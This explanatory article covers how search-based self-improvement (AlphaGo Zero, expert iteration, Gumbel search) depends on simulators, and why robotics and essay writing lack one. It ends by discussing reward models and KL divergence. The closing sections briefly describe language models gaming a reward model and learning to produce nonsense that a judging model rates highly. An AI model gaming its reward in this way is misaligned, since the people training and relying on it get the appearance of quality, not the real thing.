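# Self-improvement in domains without a simulator: real-world robotics and open-ended writing

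## How does search make a policy better?

In machine learning, self-improvement is training in which a system gets better by learning from data it produces itself. The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go without copying human games. It started from random moves and played only against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). Its successor, AlphaZero, used nearly the same method to overtake the strongest programs in chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

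Both programs practised inside a simulator, a program that reproduces the world a system acts in so that the system can try actions without taking them for real. For Go, the rules of the game are the simulator, and they are exact and take little computation to run. A robot that tidies a kitchen has no exact copy of the kitchen, and a program that writes essays has no copy of its readers and no rule for deciding which essay won. Whether either can improve itself as AlphaGo Zero did depends on whether something else can provide what AlphaGo Zero got from its simulator. Researchers have tried models learned from data, practice on real machines, systems that grade their own work, and human readers. Each substitute has to fit into the same basic mechanism, which is easiest to see in Go, where the simulator is exact.

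### The terms, in one game of Go

In a game of Go, the state, $s$, is the current position on the board. A Go program's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, assigns a probability to each legal move $a$ in that position. In modern programs, a neural network computes these probabilities. The environment is what the moves act on, which includes the board, the rules and the opponent. It returns the next position after each move and a result at the end of the game. The reward is that result expressed as a number. AlphaGo Zero's reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given once, after the last move. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, which here is one game.

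A reward that comes so late gives little help with move 40. The value function fills the gap. $V^\pi(s)$ is the reward to expect from position $s$ onward if policy $\pi$ picks the moves. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the reward to expect if the program plays move $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

It measures how much better a move is than what the policy would do on average in that position.

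Suppose a network gives three moves the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the program continues with its current policy after each move, it wins 40%, 55% and 70% of the time, respectively. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0 makes the expected reward equal to the win rate, so the value of the position is the average win rate weighted by the move probabilities, 0.475. The advantages are −0.075, +0.075 and +0.225, which means the network's most probable move is the worst of the three.

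The three advantages sum to zero when weighted by the network's own probabilities. *The Goal*, a set of online notes on policy improvement, points out that this holds for any policy. So a policy gets better by moving probability from moves with negative advantage to moves with positive advantage. The hard part is identifying those moves, which AlphaGo Zero does by searching.

### The AlphaGo Zero loop

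*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network with two outputs. Given a position, it returns a probability $p$ for each move and an estimate $v$ of who will win. Its weights are random at the start, so neither output is useful yet.

Before each move of each practice game, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search. This is a lookahead that grows a tree of possible continuations, a little at a time, and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. For every move in the tree it keeps a visit count $N$, an average value $Q$, and the prior probability $P$ that the network gave the move. A single simulation runs like this:

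1. Starting from the current position, the search walks down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the largest $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$, where
$$U(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$
and $c$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The bonus $U$ is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has hardly tried. It shrinks as visits pile up, so the measured value $Q$ gradually takes over from the network's first guess.
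2. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it, and the network evaluates it once. The network's $p$ supplies the priors for the new moves and its $v$ supplies a value.
3. That value travels back up the path. Each move on the path gains one visit, and its $Q$ becomes the average of every evaluation made below it.

Each step down the search tree requires the rules of the game, because only they determine what position follows a move. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, the search also uses the rules to score it. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in about 0.4 seconds.

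The search then turns its visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, in proportion to $N^{1/\tau}$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the distribution favours the most visited move. AlphaGo Zero set $\tau$ to 1 for the first 30 moves of a practice game, which kept the games varied. After that it set $\tau$ close to zero, which picked the most visited move. The program plays both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the winner, $z$.

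Each position in the finished game becomes a training example with two targets: the search's distribution, written in bold as $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the winner $z$. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log p + c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared term pulls the value estimate towards the game's actual result. The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's. The last term, scaled by the small constant $c'$, discourages large weights. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, those searches produce better games, and the cycle repeats. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games.

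The loop improves the policy because the search produces better moves than the network it relies on. Silver and colleagues write that Monte Carlo tree search may be viewed as "a powerful policy improvement operator", a procedure that takes a policy and returns a better one. The better policy can then serve as a training target.

In the paper's longer training run, which lasted 40 days, the network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A gap of 200 Elo points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. After 40 days of learning to copy the search, the network was still weaker without it, so it had more to learn from the search.

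Learning from search also produced a stronger player than learning from human experts. The team trained a second network of the same design to predict the experts' moves. This network predicted them more accurately than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught player surpassed it in playing strength within the first 24 hours of training.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and named it expert iteration. The slow search is the expert, and the fast network is an apprentice that learns to imitate it. The paper's experiments use Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, and isolate each half of the loop.

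The first half is training a network to imitate the search. A network trained on the choices of a plain search, which ran 10,000 simulations per move with no network to guide it, won 87 of 162 games against that search while choosing each move in a single pass. The second half is putting this network back inside the search, and the combination won 97% of games against the plain version. The network made the search about half as fast, so the fair comparison is with a plain search given twice as many simulations, and doubling the simulations won only 56% of games.

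The team also found that a network trained to match each move's share of the search visits was about 50 Elo stronger than one trained only on the move the search chose, although the two predicted that move equally well. Because the shares also reflect how strong the other moves are, training penalizes the network only slightly for confusing two moves of similar strength, but heavily for a blunder.

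Almost all of the computation goes into generating games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate practice games for AlphaZero and 64 to train its networks. AlphaZero surpassed the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. A method that needs this much practice is practical only where practice takes very little time and money.

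### Why the new policy is better everywhere

In the three-move example, suppose the search makes 1,600 visits and splits them 320, 480 and 800. The shares are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Move | Win rate | Network's probability | Contribution | Share of visits | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.2 | 0.080 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.165 | 0.3 | 0.165 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.5 | 0.350 |
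| Expected win rate | | | 0.475 | | 0.595 |

The expected win rate rises from 0.475 to 0.595. But this is only one position, and the win rates assume that the old policy plays the rest of the game. Could a change that looks good here do harm later?

The policy improvement theorem rules that out, under conditions. Call the old policy $\pi$ and the new one $\pi'$. If in every position

$$\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a) \ge V^\pi(s)$$

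then $V^{\pi'}(s) \ge V^\pi(s)$ in every position. In words: if the new policy's average action value, measured by the old policy's value function, is at least the old value in every position, then the new policy is at least as good everywhere. *Policy Improvement Theorem (Sutton & Barto)* (2021), a page of notes on the field's standard textbook, has the narrower version for policies that always pick a single move, and adds that a strict gain in some position gives a strictly better policy there.

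The proof replaces one move at a time. Suppose the new policy chooses the next move and the old policy chooses all the others. By assumption, the expected reward is no lower than if the old policy chose every move. The same assumption holds in the next position, so the new policy can choose that move too without lowering the expected reward. Repeating this to the end of the game shows that the new policy does at least as well as the old one when it chooses every move. The theorem is useful because checking each position separately, using only the old policy's values, is enough to guarantee this for whole games.

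Silver and Barreto (2022), in *Simulation-based search*, define an improvement operator as one that must return a policy whose value is at least as high as the original policy's for every state and action. The simplest is the greedy operator, whose policy always plays the move with the highest action value. In the example, that policy plays move C every time and has a win rate of 0.70.

One reason AlphaGo Zero settles for 0.595 is that a real search has only estimates of the win rates, and a greedy policy would put all its probability on whichever estimate happened to come out too high. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) showed that the visit counts approximate the policy that maximises the average action value minus a penalty for straying from the network's original probabilities, although nobody designed AlphaZero's selection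 formula with this objective in mind. The penalty weakens as the number of simulations grows, so the search stays near the network's probabilities when it has little evidence and follows the values once it has a lot.

The search also does more than the three-move table can show. A greedy step changes one move and uses the old policy for the rest, while a tree search also improves the replies and follow-ups. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes this as several steps of policy improvement at once.

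The theorem assumes exact action values and an environment, including the opponent, that stays the same. AlphaGo Zero meets neither condition, because its values are estimates and its opponent changes with every round of self-play training. Its network also copies the search imperfectly. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect the loop to work, but the evidence that it does is experimental. As a safeguard, each new AlphaGo Zero network had to win more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best before it could generate practice games. AlphaZero dropped this test and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. The two programs differed in other ways too, but search over exact rules seems reliable enough to run without a check at every round.

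### When the search is too small

That reliability depends on how much the program searches. A 19×19 Go board has 362 possible moves. A search with 1,600 simulations can look at many of them, but a search with only 16 has to skip most, which may include the good ones.

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which search makes a policy worse. Three moves have values 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling moves directly from the network earns 0.2 on average. If the program instead uses two simulations to evaluate the two most probable moves and plays the better one, it earns 0, because both are worth 0. The search does worse because it never considers the third move, which the network would have played one time in five.

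AlphaZero does not follow exactly this rule, but its methods have related weaknesses. It adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the root of the search tree so that every move has some chance of a visit, and this noise can worsen a policy that was already right. Grill and colleagues add that visit counts are whole numbers, so a small number of visits gives only a coarse distribution. A very good move found late in the search may also get too few visits to show up in the training target.

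Gumbel AlphaZero, the program that Danihelka and colleagues propose, repairs this with a neat piece of probability. It draws a random number $g(a)$ for each move from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the network's probability, and keeps the $n$ moves with the highest totals. This amounts to sampling $n$ different moves from the network's own policy, so unlikely moves get in at a fair rate. The search evaluates those moves and picks the one that maximises

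$$g(a) + \log \pi(a|s) + \sigma(Q(s,a))$$

where $\sigma$ is any increasing function. Without the last term, the pick would be an ordinary sample from the old policy. Adding the last term can change the pick only in favour of a move with at least as high a value. So for every draw of the random numbers the new choice is at least as good as the old policy's choice would have been, provided that the values are correct. In the counterexample, two moves sampled this way include the good one about 49% of the time, and a program that then plays the better of the two earns about 0.49 where the network alone earned 0.2.

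The effect in training is large when there are few simulations per move. On a 9×9 board, Danihelka and colleagues compared the two kinds of search inside MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. The standard version failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On the full-sized board with 400 simulations per move, the standard version was already excellent, and the Gumbel version matched or slightly exceeded it.

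A search improves a policy only if it samples the alternatives fairly and values them correctly. Sampling gets harder outside board games. In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues observe that many real-world problems have continuous or very numerous actions. No program can list all of these, so it has to sample a few.

### Improvement from whole attempts and a score

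Tree search requires returning to the same point in the middle of a game to try different continuations. Two simpler operators need only complete attempts and a score for each.

Best-of-N sampling draws N attempts from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The kept attempt scores at least as high as one picked at random from the same N, so the expected score does not fall. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the score identifies success without error, then the kept attempt succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time reaches 57% with eight attempts and 81% with sixteen.

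This yields a better output but doesn't change the policy. The policy improves only if the network trains on the selected attempts, which is expert iteration with an expert that uses much less compute.

Best-of-N selects among complete attempts and cannot combine the good parts of different ones. If a task requires 20 decisions in a row and the policy gets each one right half the time, only about one complete attempt in a million will get them all right. A search that could test each decision before moving on to the next would need about 40 trials in total. Real searches never have such a clear test at every step, but the example shows how much a search can gain from being able to return to the middle of a task.

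Policy gradient methods change the network directly. After an attempt, they nudge the parameters so that the actions in it become more likely if the attempt went better than expected, and less likely if it went worse:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t \hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size and $\hat{A}$ is an estimate of the advantage. Policy gradients are closely related to tree search. Grill and colleagues point out that a policy gradient takes one small step towards the solution of their compromise between value and caution, instead of solving it outright.

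"Better than expected" requires an expectation, and a value network is one way to get it. The group-relative advantage is a cheaper way, now common in the training of language models. The policy makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt's reward $r_i$ is compared with the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed, with reward 1, and six fail, with reward 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is +2.65, so the update pushes the policy harder towards rarer successes. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. The method therefore needs tasks at which the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes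 fails.

In its basic form, it also gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so a brilliant move in a lost game becomes less likely and a blunder in a won game becomes more likely. These errors tend to cancel out, but only over a great many attempts. A tree search compares moves from the same position, so it can tell a brilliant move from a blunder within a single game.

Anthony and colleagues measured this difference in Hex. They started expert iteration and REINFORCE, a classic policy gradient method, from the same network and ran each five times. Expert iteration improved faster per network evaluation, and its results varied little from run to run. But 9×9 Hex, with its small board and exact rules, is close to the best case for search.

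## Why does the search need an accurate simulator?

### Four things the rules of Go supply

A game simulator gives the search the exact next state, lets it restart from any state, provides an indisputable final score, and takes very little compute to rerun. AlphaGo Zero uses each of these properties at a different point in its loop.

At each step down its tree, the search uses the game's rules to compute the exact next state. These steps introduce no error, so the position after 30 moves is as reliable as the position after one.

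Restarts matter when the search compares moves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a search in which all the simulations for a move start from the current position, so any difference in the results comes from the move or from what followed it. In the earlier three-move example, move B wins 55% of the time and move C wins 70%. A program that played games to the end and counted wins would need about 80 games from each move, all starting from the same position, before the gap reached two standard errors.

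The final score becomes a training label. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues gave even overlong games a result, counting them as draws in chess and shogi and, in Go, scoring the board as it stood. These labels matter because the search relies heavily on the network's estimates of who is winning, and the real results correct those estimates.

A simulator makes the whole loop practical because it can repeat attempts quickly and without damage. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, or about 19 per second. This took around 2,000 of Google's specialised chips, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), but chips can run in parallel day and night, and losing a game doesn't damage any equipment. A single robot that needs one minute per attempt would take more than nine years to make 4.9 million attempts.

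| | Go | Robot in a kitchen | Writer of essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact next state | The rules give it | No exact rule for how objects move | Exact for the text, unknown for the reader's reaction |
| Restart | From any position | Someone has to put everything back, and never exactly | From any sentence |
| Final score | The rules give it | Something has to judge the result | No rule decides which essay is better |
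| Repetition | About 19 games per second | In real time, with wear and breakage | Fast to write, slow for people to read |

A program can return to any sentence of a draft and continue it differently, so writing mainly lacks the score. A robot lacks all four. Most of the difficulty comes from not having the next state, because a program can't search ahead if it can't predict what an action will do.

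### How small errors grow

Suppose a model predicts the next state correctly 99% of the time, whatever happened before. The probability that it predicts every step correctly is $0.99^{50}$, or 0.61, over 50 steps and $0.99^{200}$, or 0.13, over 200 steps. After the first wrong prediction, the search explores a future that would not have happened.

A wrong future does not always have a wrong value, though. A misplaced cup may make no difference to whether the robot loads the dishwasher. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far the values can go wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for two environments, a real one and a model, under these assumptions:

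- Both have the same states and actions, and the same policy $\pi$ acts in both.
- Each step pays a reward between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.
- In every state, the model's expected reward is off by at most $\epsilon_R$. Its next-state probabilities differ from the real ones by at most $\epsilon_T$ in total, adding up the differences over all states.

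The value of any state in the model, $\hat V^\pi(s)$, then satisfies

$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 100 steps. The effect of errors in the reward grows in proportion to the horizon, but the effect of errors in the next state grows with its square.

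In the proof, the square comes from two factors of the horizon. In one step, the model can send a share $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability to the wrong states. In a wrong state, the policy can lose all the reward it would have received from there on, which is up to one full horizon's worth. The model can make an error of this size at every step, so the total loss includes a second factor of the horizon.

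Lobel and Parr also show that this bound is often far too pessimistic. The usual proof adds up the probability that the model misplaces at each step, so the total can exceed 100%. They instead track the overlap between the real and predicted state distributions, which is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$ after $t$ steps. With $\epsilon_T/2 = 0.01$, this is $0.99^t$, the same calculation as for the model that is right 99% of the time.

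For tasks of fixed length without discounting, their formulas give the following worst cases when the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step but predicts every reward correctly. The largest possible total reward equals the number of steps.

| Steps | Overlap after all steps | Classic bound on value error | Tightest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
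| 200 | 0.13 | 199 | 113 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 1,248 | 401 |

Lengthening the task fivefold, from 10 steps to 50, increases the classic error bound 27-fold. At 500 steps, the bound exceeds the maximum total reward, so it places no useful limit on the error.

The tightest bound is one that an actual pair of environments can reach. For example, a machine might pay one coin per step forever, while a model of it includes a 1% chance of breaking permanently at each step. Although the model is almost right at every step, it badly underestimates what the machine is worth.

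*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr for the claim that the dependence on the horizon is "structurally tight". The claim holds for small errors, because the classic bound is the best linear approximation to the true worst case as the errors approach zero. With larger errors or longer horizons, the worst case levels off.

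The quadratic growth in the error also depends on rewards accumulating over the steps. Go has a single reward at the end. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the error in the value can't exceed the total probability that the model has wrongly moved from some states to others by then. With a 1% error per step, that is at most 0.39 after 50 steps and 0.87 after 200. This growth is slower, but an error of 0.39 is still enough to reverse the order of two moves whose win rates differ by 0.15.

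A model does not have to be accurate everywhere. The version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. A kitchen robot's model can be inaccurate about ladders if the policy never climbs one. But search is meant to change the policy, and the new policy may visit states where the model is less accurate.

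### Why search seeks out the errors

The simulation lemma bounds the error in a model's estimate of a fixed policy's value, but a search picks the policy that does best in the model. Lobel and Parr show that choosing this policy over the one that is really best loses at most twice that bound. Part of the loss comes from underrating the best policy, and part from overrating the chosen one. Overrating is the more dangerous error because the search favors policies that the model overrates.

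If a search compares 100 equally good moves using estimates with independent, normally distributed noise, the move with the highest estimate looks, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. This overestimate is about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 moves and about 3.2 with 1,000, so comparing more moves raises the highest estimate even though the chosen move is no better.

When the moves differ in value, picking the highest estimate still helps, but less than it seems to. If the true values vary as much as the noise in the estimates, the top-rated of 100 moves looks about 3.5 standard deviations better than average but is only about 1.8 better. If the noise is three times as wide as the true differences, the real gain falls to about 0.8.

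The gain can become a loss when the search's estimates are noisier for some moves than for others. Suppose one move is worth 1 and the search values it correctly, while 99 other moves are worth 0 and each estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 1. At least one of the 99 will almost certainly look better than the good move, so a search that picks the move with the highest estimate will almost certainly get 0 instead of 1.

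This is a realistic danger with learned models, which tend to be least accurate where they have the least data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma for a model trained on one policy's experience and used to evaluate another policy. Its bound has one term for the model's error and another for the difference between the two policies. The second term grows as the search moves away from the behaviour that produced the data.

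AlphaGo Zero's search reduces random error by averaging many evaluations of each move. Averaging 100 independent estimates cuts the noise to a tenth. The value network's errors are not fully independent, but training on the actual results of finished games corrects them over time.

Averaging over more simulations does not correct a mistake in the simulator itself. If a planner's model lets a robot's gripper pass through the edge of a table, the planner will find the short route through the table, and that route will look short in every further simulation. The loop then trains the policy to prefer that route, and the mistake would show up only when the robot tried it on a real table.

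### What computation can add

AlphaGo Zero could learn so much from the rules of Go alone because they determine which games are possible and who wins each one, and nothing outside those games affects whether a move is good. Searching a new position gives the program new, true information about Go, so in a game like this, running more computation is a way to collect more data.

A learned model of the game changes this only a little. The model may be missing a rule, but the program can play real games and correct the model where it was wrong. Once the model is right, searching with it reveals the same facts as searching with the actual rules.

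Training a language model purely on another language model's feedback gives neither model any new facts about the world, however long the training runs, because the feedback reflects only information the second model already has. The first model may even learn to produce nonsense that the second happens to rate highly, which is the selection problem again. By reasoning at length, a model can still use the information it has to reach conclusions it would miss in one quick pass. Training can then teach it to reach them directly.

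A speech recogniser that trains on its own transcripts of real recordings falls between these cases. It learns from its own transcription mistakes, but also from voices that were not in its earlier training data.

Nothing in a robot's memory determines how easily a wet plate slips, so the robot or someone else has to find out by handling wet plates. Similarly, a paragraph alone doesn't determine whether a reader will find it convincing. A program can still help choose what to find out by working out which of its uncertain assumptions affects the most conclusions. Once a person or an experiment has provided the answer, the program could reason from it.

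This argument is right about where new facts have to come from, but it doesn't follow that the gains without them must be small. Superhuman play followed from the short rules of Go, and a large language model starts with far more information than those rules contain. But outside areas such as formal proof, it has no exact check on its conclusions. In Go, every line of play leads to a result that is correct by definition, so the program can keep building on what it has worked out.

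### How accurate is accurate enough?

The policy improvement theorem requires action values, and a simulator is only one way to get them. The values don't have to be exact. In the three-move example, moves B and C differ by 0.15, so C still ranks above B if each estimate is off by less than 0.075. An error that raises all the values equally does no harm, because only the differences between moves matter.

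This gives a rough limit on how far to trust a flawed model. With a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end and 1% of the probability misplaced per step, the worst-case error stays below 0.075 for seven steps. A search could look that far ahead and use a value function for the rest, if that function is accurate. In practice, some methods also keep the search short, running a learned model for fewer than about ten steps at a time, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* attributes to compounding model errors.

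A short lookahead is still planning, and *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) shows that planning and improvement are very closely linked. Oren and colleagues call an improvement optimal if it produces the best policy that a single update can reach under given constraints. With no constraints, this is the best possible policy. In practice, though, an update often changes the policy only in some states, such as those for which the program has data. Oren and colleagues prove that the best such update is the solution to a smaller decision problem, in which the program chooses freely in those states and follows its old policy everywhere else.

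One of their examples shows why this takes more than ranking actions by their current values. A program can quit with nothing, take 10 and stop, or take 9 and face the same choice again. Its current policy is to quit, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under that policy, taking 9 is worth only 9 because the program would quit on its next turn, so the greedy choice is to take 10. A planner can find the better option of taking 9 every time, which is worth a discounted total of 90.

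Setting up the smaller problem exactly requires knowing what happens after the program leaves the chosen states. A less demanding version stops when the program leaves those states and uses the old policy's value function for everything afterward. Its solution does at least as well as a single greedy step, and it matches the optimal update if the program can never return after leaving.

The version that needs less computation only has to know what follows from actions in the chosen states. A learned model can provide this, and so can a replay buffer, a store of past experience on which a program trains repeatedly. Oren and colleagues describe such a store as an implicit model. So the best available improvement requires planning with some model of what actions lead to, but nobody has to write that model as exact rules. The proofs by Oren and colleagues assume that the transitions and the values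 at the boundary are correct. When these come from data, their errors carry over into the plan.

The second half of the paper deals with uncertain values. Oren and colleagues derive an operator that gives less weight to less reliable estimates:

$$\pi'(a|s) \propto \pi(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2(s,a)}\,\hat A(s,a)\right)$$

Here $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its error, and the constant $\tau^2$ represents how widely true advantages are likely to vary. A larger $\beta$ keeps the new policy closer to the old one. An estimate with no error gets full weight, one with $\sigma^2 = \tau^2$ gets half, and one with $\sigma^2 = 9\tau^2$ gets a tenth. In the example with 99 worthless moves, the true values have a standard deviation of about 0.1. If $\tau$ is set to that value, an apparent advantage of 2.5 shrinks to about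 0.025, and the dependable move ranks well above it.

The operator did best in a test that met its assumptions exactly. Oren and colleagues added random noise of known variance to exact action values in 20 maze-like environments, and their operator beat every alternative they tried. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from each value, a common form of caution, did not help there.

They also put the operator inside Gumbel AlphaZero on a 9×9 Go board, assuming that the variance of a move's estimate is inversely proportional to its number of visits. Over five training runs, the new version averaged 108 Elo points above the standard one, which corresponds to winning about 65% of games. With an extra network output that predicts the value of each move, the lead grew to 277 points. The same output made the standard version weaker, probably because that version cannot give less weight to the less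 reliable predictions.

Approximate versions of the operator raised average scores on ten simulated control tasks and on four simulated locomotion tasks in which the program learned only from recorded data. The locomotion result is the most relevant to whether improvement needs a simulator, because the program improved without trying any new actions during training.

Searching in an inaccurate simulator is still unsafe. The operator's derivation assumes that errors average out to zero, and the Go experiments used exact rules, so only the value estimates were uncertain. If plates never slip in a robot's model, all of its simulations share that error and their results agree. A method that treats many visits as a sign of reliability will then rate a plan that drops the real plate as the most reliable.

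## What goes wrong when the environment is ill-defined?

Even an inaccurate simulator gives a program possible futures to search and a result to aim for. Many real tasks lack one or the other. The table compares four tasks on the four things that the rules of Go provide.

| Task | Exact next state | Restart | Final score | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | The rules give it before the program commits to a move | From any position | The rules decide who won | Costs only computing time |
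| Programming with tests | Running the code gives it | From a saved copy of the files | Tests pass or fail, but may miss faults | Costs only computing time |
| Robot manipulation | Physics gives it, but only after the robot acts, and the cameras show only part of it | Someone has to put the objects back, and never exactly | Often no sensor measures success | In real time, with wear and breakage |
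| Essay writing | The old text plus one word | From any word | Readers disagree, and nobody has said which readers count | Fast to write, slow for people to read |

Programming with tests comes closest to Go. A coding system can save its files, try a change, run the tests and restore the saved copy if the change fails. Passing the tests is a less reliable measure of success than winning at Go, because code can pass every test and still contain a fault.

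### Robots: real physics, partly hidden

When a robot acts in the real world, physics determines the next state, so there is no modelling error. But the robot can observe that state only after acting, and only in part. A full milk carton and an empty one can look identical to a camera, yet they need different grips. The value of the observation "a carton in view" is therefore an average over cartons the robot can't tell apart, and the best first action may be to nudge the carton to find out which one it is.

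Programs can improve themselves even when some information is hidden. Libratus, a poker program that couldn't see its opponents' cards, finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals in 2017, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). But poker has exact rules, so a program can play practice hands on a computer. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working with robot arms at Berkeley, told the magazine that the game results all came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". She said simulations of a robot arm provided basic physics but missed the details of contact between surfaces, so a task like screwing on a bottle cap also required practice in the real world.

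A robot also has trouble comparing two actions fairly. To test two ways of gripping a cup, it has to try one, put the cup back where it was, and try the other. If the cup ends up a centimetre to the left, part of any difference in the results comes from the cup's position, and the robot needs more attempts to detect the same difference between the grips. Some actions, such as cracking an egg, can't be undone, so the robot can't try an alternative from the same state.

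After each attempt, a person or program has to judge whether it worked. A gripper can measure force and position, but no ordinary sensor measures whether a shirt is neatly folded. Many tasks also have several aims. A self-driving car should arrive promptly, obey the law and avoid endangering anyone, and someone has to decide how much each aim counts.

### Essays: a tree with no score at its leaves

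Writing has the opposite problem. A program can search a tree of possible continuations, but no rule can score the finished essay at the end of each branch.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody has specified the reader. Suppose specialists rate draft A at 0.9 and newcomers rate it at 0.3, while draft B gets 0.5 from specialists and 0.6 from newcomers. Draft A has the higher average only if more than about 43% of the readers are specialists, and nothing in either draft determines that percentage. The policy improvement theorem doesn't apply until someone chooses the readers, because a revision that raises the value for one group may lower it for another.

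Even a single known reader may be unable to say what they want. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on training with human feedback, traces the method to problems where people often cannot put their preferences into words. They can usually pick the better of two drafts, though, and developers have used such choices to build a substitute score.

### Training on what people seem to like

The usual substitute is a reward model, a network that learns from many such comparisons to predict which of two outputs people will prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher.

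In August 2024, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy imagined training AlphaGo on human preferences. As the news site The Decoder reported, people would compare board positions, about 100,000 comparisons would train a reward model, and AlphaGo would learn to reach positions that the reward model rated highly. Those positions would look good to people but might not lead to wins.

Karpathy called a language model's reward model "just a vibe check". He also wrote, in a passage excerpted by the programmer Simon Willison, that nobody had yet convincingly shown production-grade "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale. He attributed this to the lack of an equivalent to winning a game in such domains. His examples of tasks without an objective reward were summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about installing software, telling a joke and rewriting Java code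 in Python.

Part of this claim became outdated within weeks. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that come from an exact check such as matching a known answer or passing a unit test. Nearly every other major AI lab followed, according to Willison (2025). Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) describes this kind of training as the "de facto new major stage" in building a language model. This training can be used on one of his four examples, because a program can run the Java and Python versions on the same inputs and compare the results.

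Developers now use reinforcement learning for open-ended tasks. In one version, which Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call standard in *Rubric Dropout*, a language model marks each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. These marks are still a stand-in for the real reward, so Karpathy's main objection still applies. He also wrote that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can't run for very long because the model soon learns to game the reward model, and researchers had already measured how soon this happens.

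### How far can a stand-in score be pushed?

Measuring this requires a way to express how far training has moved a policy from where it started. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a given prompt, it compares the probability that the new policy $\pi$ gives to each possible output $y$ with the probability under the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

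The KL divergence between two policies is zero if they are identical. If the new policy always writes an answer that the old one wrote one time in 55, the divergence is $\log 55$, or about 4. People often call it a distance, although it can change if the two policies swap places.

The standard formula for the KL divergence between best-of-N sampling and the base policy, $\log N - (N-1)/N$, is an upper bound, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes. The actual divergence is smaller when the policy keeps producing the same few answers.

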